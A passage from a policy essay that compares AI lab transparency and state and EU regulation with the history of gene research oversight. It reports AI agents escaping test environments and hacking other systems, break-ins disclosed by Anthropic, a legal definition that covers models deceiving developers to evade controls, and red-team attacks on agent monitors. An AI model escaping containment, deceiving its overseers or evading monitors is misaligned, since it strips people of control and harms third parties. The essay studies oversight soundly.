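| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | A summary of the training data | Technical documents on request; serious incidents with the riskiest models | The European Commission can evaluate models |

A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the New York law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the Illinois law the first state law to require annual independent audits (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

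California's AI incident reports are more like the confidential gene therapy reports made to the FDA than the public ones made to the NIH. They go to the state's emergency services office and are exempt from public-records requests. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary without names, much like the quarterly one that the biotechnology industry once proposed. But California does not have the FDA's power to stop the work.

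The published frameworks are closer to the NIH's channel, with the large exception that a developer may redact its documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify its redactions, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Here too the company first decides what is secret, and the state would have to challenge that decision afterwards.

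California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, along with models that deceive their developers to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 may not have counted, since they physically hurt nobody, as far as is known. The NIH wanted reports of every serious event in gene therapy. California's much narrower definition may miss near-accidents that would warn of a serious accident.

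The EU's law comes closest to the FDA's model. The Commission can ask for technical documents and must protect trade secrets in them. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the law has a gap similar to that in the NIH's 1976 guidelines, which did not cover research without federal funding.

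It is too early to know whether any of these laws makes companies more open. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models scored slightly higher on transparency, mostly because they explained more about how people may use their models. But companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign. The surveys of biologists with industry ties had the same selection problem.

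An Illinois auditor could become a compulsory version of METR, with access that a company cannot withdraw. The public benefit will depend on what auditors can publish. A confidential audit helps only if officials read it and can act on it.

Labs will also have to work with several definitions and deadlines at once, as gene therapy researchers did before 2001. A single federal law would be simpler, but it could also remove protections. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises a leaked draft bill from Anthropic for how much state law it would have overridden. Mowshowitz reprints a reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said the company had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one California passed. Rules can be simplified without removing channels, since the NIH kept its public one for years after adopting most of the FDA's definitions.

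### Should labs publish their methods?

Openness helps safety mainly by letting more people look for mistakes. METR caught the miscounted survey answer because it had Anthropic's evidence. Outside scientists could catch more, and as Cotra points out, they would suffer from a disaster but, unlike lab employees, would not profit from speed.

Labs also learn from one another mostly through publications, because sharing privately with a competitor is legally and socially awkward. Cotra often talks to lab researchers who study other companies' papers and risk reports for practical help with training and monitoring but find too little detail to copy the methods. A lab that hides its monitoring methods may therefore leave its rivals' models less safe, just as biologists who withheld protocols left others to repeat the same failures.

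Published detail also helps people with bad intentions and helps rivals build stronger models. Nobody in biology argued that it was dangerous for a competitor to clone insulin sooner. In AI, many researchers and some company leaders think the whole field is moving too fast, so a lab can sincerely call a training method both a trade secret and a hazard. Anthropic's reason for its November redactions fits either description. One way to tell the motives apart is to see whether a lab would let a government read the full text under a duty of secrecy, since a lab worried only about acceleration should have little objection. Mowshowitz favours a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would test this.

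The case for publishing is stronger for flaws in safeguards than for training methods. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at OpenAI that October also found weaknesses. Publishing such weaknesses before they are fixed would help someone evade the monitors, but publishing them afterwards would mostly help other labs check their own systems.

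Evidence about past failures is the easiest to publish because it gives rivals little they can use. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not covered its human-feedback platforms, where outside workers rate a model's answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and involved about 50,000 people. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other admissions, including that unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. These disclosures embarrassed Anthropic but did not help its competitors. Because they came from the company itself, outsiders cannot tell whether it left out something worse.

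### What carries over from gene research

The relaxation of the recombinant DNA rules is a dangerous precedent to apply to AI labs. Officials could safely relax those rules because academics everywhere were using the same weakened bacteria as the companies without getting sick. Only an AI lab's own staff and a few invited testers use its strongest unreleased models, so no large independent group has experience that could offer similar reassurance. METR's October reviewers did offer reassurance, but it rested on the models' limited abilities and will weaken as the models improve.

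The FDA's experience applies to AI labs. A company can keep secrets from rivals and still be overseen if officials have a right to the full record and the power to act on it. A lab that shows METR its training data could show the same data to a regulator. But the public also needs a version of the record, with someone other than the company deciding what to redact.

A right of access is not enough if the record is incomplete, as it was in the Pennsylvania trial. Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed some transcripts because the company used a quick automated search to disclose the incidents sooner. An overseer with a right to every document would have received an honest but incomplete answer. EconoTimes quoted Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, making a related point about METR's new access, that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat. Regulators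 would therefore need staff who can rerun a lab's search, and so far no American state requires its officials to do that.
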